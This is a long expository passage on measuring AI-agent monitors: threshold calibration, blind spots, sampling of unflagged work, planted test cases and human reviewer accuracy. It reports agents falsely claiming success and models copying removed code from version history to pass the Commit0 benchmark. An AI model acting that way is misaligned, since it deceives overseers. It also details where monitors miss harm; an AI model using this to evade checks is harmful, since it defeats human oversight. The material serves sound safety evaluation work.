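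*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm with a certified limit on its false-alarm rate. The team tested it on an agent that attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer and failed 71, usually while reporting success. The monitor adds up signs of trouble over the run, such as repetition and unusually long output, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The team started with a very high threshold and lowered it for as long as they could still prove, using the successful runs, that the false-alarm rate was within the limit. With the limit set at 10% of successful runs, the alarm went off in 6.6% of them and caught 42% of the failures, at a median of 31 steps before the end.

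They then randomly split the 290 successful runs into three parts, for building the monitor, setting the threshold and testing, and repeated this 200 times. The false-alarm rate in the test part exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the repetitions, close to the 5% risk they had accepted. The agent's failures were ordinary ones it had no reason to hide, so the result supports the statistical method more than the monitor's use against deliberate harm.

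### Good rankings and unusable alarms

Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC involves no threshold and weights every comparison between a harmful and a harmless case equally. Suppose each of the ten harmful trajectories in the invented month outscored exactly 99% of the harmless trajectories. The AUROC would be 0.99, but about 10,000 harmless trajectories would rank above all the harmful ones, and staff who read the top 500 would find none of the harmful ones.

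Gao examined whether monitors with good rankings also make good alarms. In each of four settings, the study compares a monitor that reads text, a probe of the model's internal activity, and a combination of the two. Gao trained the monitors on one set of cases, certified thresholds for false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% on a second set, and applied those thresholds unchanged to a third. The table shows selected monitors. The first two rows are combinations, and the rest are probes.

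| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detection at the 5% threshold | Detection at the 10% threshold | Actual false alarms at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction (main probe) | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 (18.7%) |
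| The same (alternative probe) | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.874 | none certified | none certified | none certified |

Gao decided beforehand that a usable alarm should detect at least 80% of harmful cases at both thresholds, but no monitor did. The probes were still useful in the first two settings. For high-stakes requests, adding a probe to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% threshold from 38% to 64%.

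The gap between ranking and detection is widest for the alternative probe in the planted-instruction setting, which comes from the AgentDojo benchmark. The probe's AUROC of 0.92 is higher than that of the main probe, but it caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% threshold. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as about 9%. Part of the gap arises because the two figures use different units. Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts, but each case in the detection figures consists of ten attempts at the same task. A case counts as a false alarm if any harmless attempt scores above the threshold, which pushes the threshold up. When Gao recalibrated with one attempt per case, the text monitor's detection at the 5% threshold went from 2 of 38 to 5 of 14. The samples are small, but they suggest that operators whose agents retry failed tasks need a different threshold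 from those whose agents try once.

In the browser setting, Gao had 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 required for a 10% false-alarm rate. The test set contained 2,237 scored moments, but scoring more moments from the same tasks does not make up for having too few independent tasks. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold and never raised an alarm, and Gao does not report the zero false alarms as a success.

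A probe with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. In the refusal setting, Gao retrained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell. This was an exploratory test on data that Gao had already inspected. A similar attempt at the 5% threshold reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

The study cannot show how often such monitors fail in practice. Its four settings are not a random sample, and the two agent settings each use one small model and one layer of its activity. The planted-instruction test also had only 38 harmful cases, below the minimum of 40 Gao set in advance. Gao did not measure the cost of reviews or test agents that try to evade the monitor. The study does show that a lab comparing monitors at the flag rate it can handle should also count alerts in its own unit.

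### Thresholds that fail on new data

The probe's 18.7% false-alarm rate in the table came from a threshold that Gao had certified for 10%. That threshold would have raised four false alarms on the 100 harmless calibration cases, but it raised 14 on the 75 test cases. The text monitor and the combined monitor did slightly worse, at 20.0%. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, as the certificate requires, a result as bad as the probe's would have occurred less than once in 500 tries. But the two sets came from different user tasks.

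The other studies ran into the same problem. When Kumar and colleagues switched to a stronger model for planning but kept the same threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled, so the threshold needs to be recalibrated when the model changes. Raghav found that a threshold set on the probe's training runs, and meant to flag about 5% of harmless runs, flagged 29% of them. A trained monitor is fitted to its training data, so its scores on that data are a poor guide to its scores on other data.

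A threshold can also meet its target false-alarm rate on average but exceed it for one group. At Gao's 5% setting, the text monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of harmless cases overall but on 14% of those involving the messaging service Slack. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) found a larger gap using a University of Oxford benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. They set thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts, then applied them to transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the request called for something harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. A lab may want to know about such requests anyway, but the alerts would require more reviews than it had budgeted for.

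Operators can spot an overall failure quickly. If a threshold set to flag 0.05% of traffic starts flagging 0.1%, alerts double within days. A failure confined to one kind of task shows up only if someone breaks the count down by task.

### When many cases share the top score

The calculations so far assume that the operator can place the threshold anywhere, but many monitors are language models that rate suspicion from 1 to 10, so large numbers of cases get identical scores. If 1% of harmless trajectories score 10, a threshold of 10 flags all of them and any higher threshold flags nothing, so no threshold can achieve a false-positive rate between zero and 1%. In the invented month, about 10,000 harmless trajectories would tie at the top, and staff who can review only 500 would have to choose among them at random. Certification does not help, because if the highest score in the calibration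 sample is 10, the rule of alerting only above that score never produces an alert.

In the Oxford benchmark, this floor was sometimes very high. One monitor judged the intent of the whole conversation, and its false-positive rate on the planted-instruction transcripts never fell below 63%. The harmless versions of those transcripts contain the same planted instruction, which the agent ignores, but the monitor reacted to the instruction anyway. Pramod and colleagues also tested a 2% limit, which is forty times the rate the invented month allows. When the model Gemma 4 did the scoring, they found no usable threshold at that limit in five of the six combinations of their three main monitors and two kinds of attack.

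Tied scores below the maximum also leave part of the false-alarm limit unused. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none. A 10% limit therefore required a threshold of 10, and the monitor detected only 55% of one kind of attack, while most other models detected over 90%.

Finer scores help if the extra detail carries information. Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings per message for most models, which gives steps of 0.2, and for some safety classifiers they used the model's probability for the verdict "unsafe". They also recommend counting how many distinct scores a monitor produces. In one faulty setup, the model reached its output limit while still reasoning, and the software recorded the lowest score each time this happened. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, which revealed the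 fault without labeled cases.

### Alerts that arrive in time

A detection rate normally counts any alert on a harmful trajectory, even one raised after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues instead mark a harm window in each transcript, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that completes the harmful goal. In one phishing transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. They credit a monitor only if its first alert falls inside the window.

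They tested 17 monitor configurations on two kinds of misuse. In one, a user spreads a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests, and in the other, material that the agent reads contains a planted instruction. These are results for four configurations that used Gemma 4, with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts:

| What the monitor judges | Spread-out requests: detected | Spread-out requests: in the window | Planted instructions: detected | Planted instructions: in the window |
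|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, seen in context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious passages that a first model picks out | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that best detected spread-out requests had the worst timing. Almost all the mistimed alerts were early, and at most 3% of harmful transcripts got their first alert too late. Not all early alerts are mistakes. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 were reactions to preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, which their labels deliberately place before the window. Many of the whole-conversation monitor's early alerts came one message early, on the user's request that the agent was about to carry out. When the researchers counted only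 its scores on the agent's messages, the share of its alerts inside the window rose from 17% to 41%.

The percentages in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best threshold for each column on the same transcripts they used for evaluation. With a threshold fixed in advance, the share of spread-out attacks caught inside the window fell from 50% to 38% for the monitor in the last row, and from 43% to 21% for the one above it. A single model wrote all the agents' continuations and simulated their tools, and language models labeled where harm began in the spread-out attacks. A second model labeled 40 transcripts and chose exactly the same message about two-thirds of the time.

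An alert inside the window may still come too late for a person to act. The median window was ten messages long for spread-out requests and two for planted instructions, and an agent can get through two messages in seconds. Earlier warning may not be possible. In Raghav's development runs on one model, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 for predicting whether the current call would leak the secret, 0.75 one call earlier, and 0.53, close to guessing, for predicting whether the run would ever leak it. If a lab wants a person to decide before the harm occurs, the software has to hold the agent at the flagged action until someone responds, so each false alarm also delays a harmless agent.

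## Sampling below the threshold to find what was missed

A certified false-alarm rate gives no information about harmful trajectories that score too low to raise an alert. To find those, people have to review a below-threshold sample, which is a set of trajectories that raised no alert. Banks use such samples to check their own thresholds and call this below-the-line testing.

### Why a monitor looks better when people review only its alerts

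Suppose that staff in the invented month use the higher threshold and open every alert. They find five of the ten harmful trajectories, so the monitor's detection rate is 50%. But nobody opened the five it missed, so the staff's records contain only the five they found, and the monitor appears to have caught everything.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive test mainly to patients who tested positive on a cheaper one. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it with an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 people scanned for cancer, 100 have abnormal scans, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers,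 or 91%.

Dividing the cancers found in each group by the share of the group that had a biopsy corrects this figure. Three-quarters of the abnormal group had one, so its 50 cancers represent about 67 (50 ÷ 0.75). Only a tenth of the normal group did, so its 5 cancers represent 50 (5 ÷ 0.1). The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The bias also inflates the false-positive rate, which appears to be 42% but is about 9% after correction.

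The correction works only if, within each group, the choice of patients for biopsy had nothing to do with whether they were ill. If the 40 people with normal scans had biopsies because of worrying symptoms, their 5 cancers represent fewer than 50. Similarly, a lab can scale up what reviewers find in a random sample, but not what they find after an employee complains or a text search turns up a suspicious phrase, because nobody knows what share of similar cases complaints and searches catch.

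Another mistake is to check flagged and unflagged work by different methods. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is when positive results get a better follow-up test than negative ones. A lab would make this mistake if people reviewed its alerts while a cheap model checked the unflagged work. The model would miss some harm that people would have recognized, so the monitor's measured detection rate would be too high.

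Prostate cancer screening shows how many cases a threshold can miss. Doctors traditionally recommended a biopsy when a man's blood level of PSA, a protein made by the prostate, exceeded 4.0 nanograms per milliliter. In one large prevention trial, untreated men had a biopsy at the end of the study even if their PSA was low. According to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*, about 15% of those with PSA below the threshold and a normal physical examination had cancer, and no PSA level was low enough to rule it out.

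### How banks test below the line

The bank first chooses a band just under the current threshold. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes lowering the threshold by a margin derived from a statistical model, so that the software raises extra alerts. The bank can do this in a separate test environment, where investigators review the extra alerts as if they were real. Protiviti's *Tuning Suspicious Transaction Monitoring Scenarios* calls these reviews "pseudo investigations". If the band contains too many cases to read, the investigators take a random sample.

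The bank then compares the results with those from its ordinary alerts. Suppose 30% of ordinary alerts lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). If 20% of the sampled cases also warranted one, the band below the threshold yields SARs nearly as often as the alerts do, and the bank should probably lower the threshold. If only 1% did, the bank has a reason to keep the threshold where it is. It can also test above the threshold by checking which reports it would have lost with a higher one.

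Deloitte warns that a wish to keep costs low can influence how analysts judge alerts sampled from below the threshold. Each suspicious case they find is a reason to lower the threshold and hire more staff. Mixing the sampled alerts into the ordinary queue without a label would make it harder for analysts to let costs sway their judgment. A bank must also act on what it learns, which U.S. Bank failed to do when its own tests found suspicious activity below the threshold.

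The number of cases to sample depends on how precise the answer must be. In *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models*, a thesis written at Delft University of Technology with the Dutch bank Rabobank, Vis (2022) starts from a tolerance, the largest acceptable share of cases below the threshold that an analyst would consider worth investigating further. With a tolerance of 20%, Vis samples 264 cases, enough to estimate a share of about 20% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The threshold passes if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 20%, which allows at most 39 cases worth investigating, or about 15% of the sample.

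Vis calculates the interval by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The simpler textbook formula uses an approximation that is inaccurate when a sample contains only a few finds. When a sample contains none, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the sample had proved that there was nothing to find.

If the bank has no threshold yet, it can test several candidates. Vis recommends starting with the middle one and discarding half of the remaining candidates after each test. With 20 candidates, this takes at most five tests, or 1,320 reviews. At ten minutes per review, the low end of Vis's estimate, that is 220 hours. In simulations of three kinds of suspicious transactions, this method needed fewer reviews than the alternatives, but Vis did not test it on real transactions.

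These sample sizes suit banks because cases worth investigating are fairly common near a bank's threshold. In the invented month, though, perhaps 0.5% of the trajectories just under the threshold are harmful. A sample of 264 would contain one or two of them on average and would have about a 27% chance of containing none. Vis's method allows a smaller sample of 94 cases when the expected share is 5%, because it keeps the margin of error at about five percentage points. That margin is useless for a lab, where about one in 200,000 unflagged trajectories is harmful.

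### Harm near the line and harm the monitor cannot see

Sampling just below the threshold shows whether it is in the right place, but not whether the monitor gives low scores to some kinds of harm.

Vis illustrates this with a rule that flags customers by how much money they send abroad. Suppose the bank is considering a threshold of €25,000 and samples only customers who sent between €20,000 and €25,000. Few of them look suspicious, so the bank accepts the threshold. But many launderers may be sending less than €20,000, and the sample would miss them all. Vis therefore prefers to sample from everything below the threshold. For a lab, this means a uniform sample, in which every unflagged trajectory has the same chance of selection.

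Both kinds of miss appear in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026). The system it describes uses a lightweight gate to decide which of an agent's actions a language model should inspect. In a test on 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, the gated system detected 73% of the unsafe ones, compared with 82% when the model inspected every action. The gate reduced inspections by about 71%.

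Ten unsafe runs were caught only when the model inspected everything. In five, the gate could not recognize the problem because the log identified each click by an element number and left out the text of the button or link. In the other five, the model inspected the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few to flag the run. Lowering the threshold might have caught these five, and sampling just below it might have revealed them. Neither would have helped much with the clicks, which could have received any score.

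*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports a blind spot that was sometimes much larger. Researchers introduced faults into agents' work on problems such as grade-school math and used fixed rules to detect how the agents responded. One response, which they call quiet replacement, made up 10% to 85% of the fault events they could classify. The rules could not represent this response, so no threshold would have caught it.

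A uniform sample can reveal such blind spots because selection does not depend on the score, so an agent cannot avoid being sampled by learning what scores low. But most of the reviews go to ordinary work, and when harm is rare, the sample seldom includes any. In the invented month, 500 uniform reviews have about a 1 in 400 chance of including any of the five harmful trajectories that the higher threshold misses.

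### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read n random unflagged trajectories and find no harm. The rule of three, used earlier for false alarms, then puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the harmful share of unflagged trajectories at about 3/n.

With 100 clean reviews, the limit is about 3%. That sounds low, but 3% of the roughly 999,500 unflagged trajectories in the invented month is about 30,000. The table shows how slowly the limit falls as the sample grows:

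| Random reviews, all clean | Time needed at 500 reviews a month | Missed cases still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 days | about 30,000 |
| 500 | 1 month | about 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 10 months | about 600 |
| 50,000 | 8 years | about 58 |
| 259,000 | 43 years | 10 |

The last row accounts for the sample being a large part of the traffic. If ten harmful trajectories are present and reviewers read a share s of the unflagged traffic, they miss all ten with probability (1 − s)¹⁰. That probability falls to 5% when s is about 26%. To rule out even one missed case with the same confidence, they would have to read 95% of the unflagged traffic.

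Drug researchers use the rule when a trial records no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, as well as how many patients they studied. The same applies to a lab's sample. If reviewers recognize only 80% of the harm they read, every limit in the table rises by about a quarter.

A small uniform sample is still worth taking because it can reveal a large failure. Suppose a faulty update makes 1% of trajectories harmful in a way the monitor cannot detect. The number of alerts would not change, but a random sample of 300 trajectories would have about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one. A lab that publishes results from such a sample should give the upper limit on missed cases along with the number found. Otherwise, readers may take "no harm found in 300 reviews" as evidence that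 the monitor misses nothing, when it is consistent with nearly 10,000 missed cases in the month.

### What lawyers learned from elusion tests

In US lawsuits, each side may have to search large collections of email and hand over the relevant documents. An elusion test checks what the search missed. Reviewers read a random sample of the null set, which consists of the documents that the search did not select and those that reviewers judged irrelevant. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant.

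A 2023 patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how misleading a low elusion rate can be. Deal Genius handed over 54 documents after a court-ordered search. It then sampled 2,397 of the roughly 591,000 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, for an elusion rate of 0.08%. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro applied that rate to the null set, which had since grown to about 663,000 documents, and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained. With only two finds, the true number could plausibly be from about 70 to 2,000, and even the low end of that range is more than the 54 documents the search produced.

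The elusion rate was low mainly because relevant documents were rare. The same is true in the invented month, where the higher threshold has an elusion rate of 0.0005% but misses half of the harm. Favro mentions that the two sides in a lawsuit may agree to stop searching when the rate is below a benchmark such as 2%. Two percent of this null set would be more than 13,000 documents. A lab should therefore compare the estimated number of missed cases with the number the monitor caught.

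O2COOL had also asked for a search that combined two people's names with words about the product. It returned 28 documents, all relevant, and none of them had been in the random sample. Favro, the special master appointed by the court to settle the dispute, took this as a reason to doubt the test. But a sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time, so their absence is only weak evidence of a problem with the test. The episode better supports his decision to order a review of another targeted search's results, which came to only 50 documents, because a good search finds missed documents more efficiently than a random sample, even though the sample can estimate how many there are.

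ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling documents that reviewers have already read as well as those left unreviewed, because sampling only the unreviewed ones (an elusion sample) can make the search look more complete than it was. In a lab, the equivalent of the already-read documents would include alerts that reviewers closed as harmless.

### Weighting each find by its chance of selection

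An operator can sample heavily near the threshold, where missed harm is more likely, and lightly elsewhere. The operator then needs to weight each find by one divided by its selection probability, so a trajectory that had a 1 in 4 chance of selection counts as four. Cronin and Vickers applied the same correction to the biopsies.

Suppose the company in the invented month uses the higher threshold and pays for a one-time check of the unflagged work. About 9,500 of those trajectories lie between the higher and lower thresholds, and about 990,000 lie below both. Reviewers recognize all the harm they read, and obtain these results:

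| | Between the thresholds | Below both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 9,500 | 990,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Reviews | 2,375 | 495 |
| Harmful trajectories found | 1 | 0 |
| Weight of each find | 4 | 2,000 |
| Estimated misses | 4 | 0 |

The monitor caught five harmful trajectories and missed an estimated four, so its estimated detection rate is 5/9, or 56%. It actually missed five, three between the thresholds and two below both, so its true detection rate is 50%.

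The estimate is close partly by luck. The sample had a 42% chance of including none of the three harmful trajectories between the thresholds, and the estimated detection rate would then almost certainly have been 100%. With two of them in the sample, it would have been 38%. Finding one harmful trajectory below both thresholds would have added 2,000 estimated misses and reduced the estimated detection rate to about 0.2%. Over many repetitions, the estimated number of misses would average exactly five, the true number, but only because one repetition in a thousand would find harm below both thresholds. The estimates from the other 999 would be based entirely on the harm between the thresholds.

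Cronin and Vickers show the same instability. In their example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 people with normal scans raises the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. They also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected AUROC averaged 0.76, close to the true value of 0.75, but single studies commonly ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. The correction was much steadier in a published study of heart disease with 32 known misses. Changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved the corrected detection rate of 65% by only about three percentage points.

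A lab with only one or two finds should therefore report a range for each part of the sample. In the worked example, as many as 17 harmful trajectories could lie between the thresholds and about 6,000 below both. The lab can still use the estimate for the range between the thresholds to decide whether to adopt the lower one. If that range holds four harmful trajectories instead of three, then by the earlier cost calculation the lower threshold is justified if averting one is worth more than about $150,000, down from about $198,000.

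Leaving out the weights can make the estimated detection rate badly wrong. Vis estimates this rate by dividing the share of suspicious cases above the threshold by the sum of the shares above and below it. That is correct only if there are as many cases above the threshold as below it. In the invented month, about 1% of alerts and 0.0005% of other trajectories are harmful, so the formula would give a detection rate of 99.95% for a monitor that misses half of the harmful trajectories. Vis's main measure, the share of cases below the threshold that are suspicious, does not have this problem.

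The US Internal Revenue Service directs most of its audits at returns that look wrong, partly by using a scoring formula. Its National Research Program also audits a random sample of returns, selected at rates that vary by type of taxpayer. The IRS weights the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and uses them to update the scoring formula. This works because errors on tax returns are common, so a sample of thousands contains many of them. A lab could copy the design, but if ten in a million trajectories were harmful, a sample of thousands would usually contain none, and the lab would have no finds to weight or use to improve its monitor.

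### Sampling by task or permission

The operator can also divide the unflagged work into groups, or strata, by what the agent was doing or had permission to do. Suppose the agent had access to secret keys or could delete production data in 20,000 of the invented month's trajectories. If only these trajectories could cause a serious loss, the operator can sample them separately.

To rule out ten missed cases in this group, reviewers would still need to read about 26% of it, but that is now about 5,200 trajectories, or ten months of reviews, compared with 43 years for all the traffic. If 500 reviews from this group found no missed cases, the upper limit for the group would be about 120. The same result from 500 reviews spread over all the traffic would leave a limit of about 6,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers similarly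 narrow their question by applying the rule of three to patients of a particular age or sex.

If reviewers find nothing in the group they sampled, they still know nothing about the other 980,000 trajectories, which the operator may have wrongly considered safe. An operator who sorted trajectories by their intended permissions would have put the September 2026 breach at OpenAI in a group considered safe, because that environment was supposed to be isolated. Taking a small sample from every group, including those that seem safe, protects against this mistake.

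### A second monitor that works differently

If random reviews find too little, a second monitor can pick unflagged cases for people to read. It should look for different signs of trouble than the first, or it will tend to miss the same cases.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that compares groups of agents, such as different models working on the same benchmark, without needing a definition of misbehavior. A language model summarizes each action, leaving out task-specific details, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others, and a person decides whether those actions are a problem.

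The tool revealed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The project's version history still contained the original code, and some models copied it. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 19%. A monitor that checks for a fixed set of misbehaviors might have missed the copying, because programmers normally read a project's history. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it rated the action as not suspicious until they gave it a report of the issue.

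They also measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehavior:

| Benchmark | In the order the tool suggests | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | about 3 | about 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | about 4 | about 91 |

The random order did fairly well because the misbehavior was common. On SWE-bench, for example, about 2% of the model's actions involved the version history. Ten harmful trajectories in a million, each harmful in a different way, would not form a visible cluster on the map. The tool would also have trouble detecting behavior that is equally common in every group, since it highlights only differences between groups.

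The cases a second monitor catches show what kind of harm the first one misses. When Zhong and colleagues added examples found by their tool to the instructions of other monitors, the AUROC of the weaker ones rose by up to 6.5 percentage points. But these cases can't be used to estimate how much harm remains, because the second monitor did not choose them at random and the selection probabilities needed to weight them are unknown.

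A lab can estimate the first monitor's detection rate from its overlap with the second, but only if the harm that the second finds is no easier for the first to detect than other harm. If the second monitor leads people to eight harmful trajectories and the first had already flagged six of them, the estimate would be 75%. The 100% overlap between OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports is weak evidence because employees may notice only the obvious cases. Two language models with similar training and instructions could also produce a misleading estimate, because they would flag mostly the same harm, and harm that neither could detect would not be counted.

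## Planted test cases and the accuracy of human reviewers

Real harm is too rare for an operator to measure a monitor's detection rate from real cases alone. Even if staff learned of all ten harmful trajectories in the invented month, a monitor that flagged five of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. The operator can get more evidence from planted cases, which are known harmful examples put into the stream to test the monitor or its reviewers. Because the operator already knows these examples are harmful, it can identify every one that the monitor or reviewers miss.

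### Testing the monitor and testing the reviewer

A planted case can slip through at two points. The monitor may score it below the threshold, or a reviewer may open the alert and close it as harmless. If somebody opens every alert, the share of harmful cases that the whole system catches is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate:

overall detection = d × r

Suppose an operator plants 50 harmful trajectories and 40 of them raise alerts. The estimate of d is then 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. If reviewers recognize 32 of those 40 as harmful, the estimate of r is also 80%. Together, the monitor and reviewers caught 32 of the 50, or 64%, with an interval of about 49% to 77%. The operator would need about 250 planted cases to estimate d to within five percentage points.

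The product is correct only if the lab measures r on cases that the monitor flagged. A lab that tests its reviewers on a separate set of easier examples will overestimate r and therefore the overall rate.

Testing the monitor on planted trajectories takes only computing time, while testing the reviewers uses part of the review budget. The reviewers' test cases also have to arrive in the ordinary queue without a label, because people may read more carefully when they know a case is a test.

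Measuring only the first rate is an easy mistake. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had left out operators' ability to resolve alarms when it rated the performance of airport body scanners, and recommended that it measure the scanners and staff together. Likewise, GovAI wants AI companies to publish the share of test attacks that reach human review, but this figure does not measure whether the reviewer recognized the attack.

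### Why people miss rare things

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran the best-known experiment on rare targets in 2005, using an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and later studies have found it in searches for cancers on mammograms and hazards on the road.

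*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, which may indicate publication bias, so the average effect could be overstated.

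Reviewers see only the alerts, so the rate that matters for them is the precision of the alerts. In the invented month, precision is 1% at the higher threshold and 0.08% at the lower one. Lowering the threshold may therefore reduce r as well as add work. If reviewers catch 80% at the higher threshold, they find four of the five harmful trajectories. At the lower threshold, even with enough reviewers to open all 10,000 alerts, they would have to catch more than half of the eight harmful trajectories to do better. The earlier estimate that the 9,500 extra reviews would catch 2.4 more harmful trajectories assumed that r stayed at 80%.

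Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those whose kind appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These frequencies apply to each kind of item separately, so a reviewer might stay alert to common forms of misconduct and still overlook an unusual one. Nearly all research on rare targets uses pictures that people inspect for seconds. A trajectory can take many minutes to read, and the size of the effect in trajectory review is unknown.

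Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including responding more slowly and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also raised false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered planted targets through a visual search task. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a letter T or O among similar shapes. Detection of the real targets rose from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms. But in one version of another experiment, with 160 students, every planted target was the same letter, and only detection of that letter improved. A lab that plants only cases of data theft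 might likewise make its reviewers better at noticing data theft but not sabotage.

The feedback reviewers get also matters. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave people feedback after every trial, probably because a long run of "correct, nothing there" reminds them how rare targets are. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets, which made targets seem more common. A lab could do the same by telling reviewers which planted cases they caught or missed, without confirming each harmless alert they closed.

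Planting may not be the best way to raise r. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials (planted cases) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. However, adding a second reader doubles the number of reviews and does not reveal what both readers missed.

### False weapons in airport X-ray images

Airports have planted test cases on a far larger scale than any AI lab has. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the scan again with the artificial threat removed, in case the bag also holds a real one. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores on these tests fall too low.

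In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed four years of records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first indication of a screener's performance, but for decisions about someone's job the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, which by their formula would take about 170 and 390 images per screener.

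A lab would struggle to reach those numbers. Suppose five people share the 500 monthly reviews and 2.9% of the cases are planted, as at that airport. Each reviewer would see about three planted cases a month and would need almost three years to reach 100. The five together would reach 100 in about seven months, so the lab could measure their accuracy as a group by then.

Buser and colleagues also compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results on about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores were more likely to pass these tests. This is good evidence that planted cases can be used to rank reviewers, but it does not show that someone who catches 88% of planted images would catch 88% of real weapons.

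### How well people review agents' work

Several studies from 2026 put known problems into an AI agent's work and counted how many people caught:

| What people reviewed | Share of items with the problem | Share of the problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's requests, with a short description | 50% | 45% |
| The same requests, with a full log | 50% | 68% |
| The same requests, with a statement of their consequences | 50% | 76% |
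| An agent's actions over a simulated day | 39% | about 60% |
| An agent's code, with defects that passed the visible checks | 33% | 39% |

The first three rows come from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 960 requests, half of them harmful. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built earlier from the raw invoices. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer connects it with the earlier step. Showing the log produced most of the improvement, and the further gain from stating the consequences could be due to chance. Fuller displays also made people slightly more likely to reject harmless requests and roughly doubled the time they took to decide.

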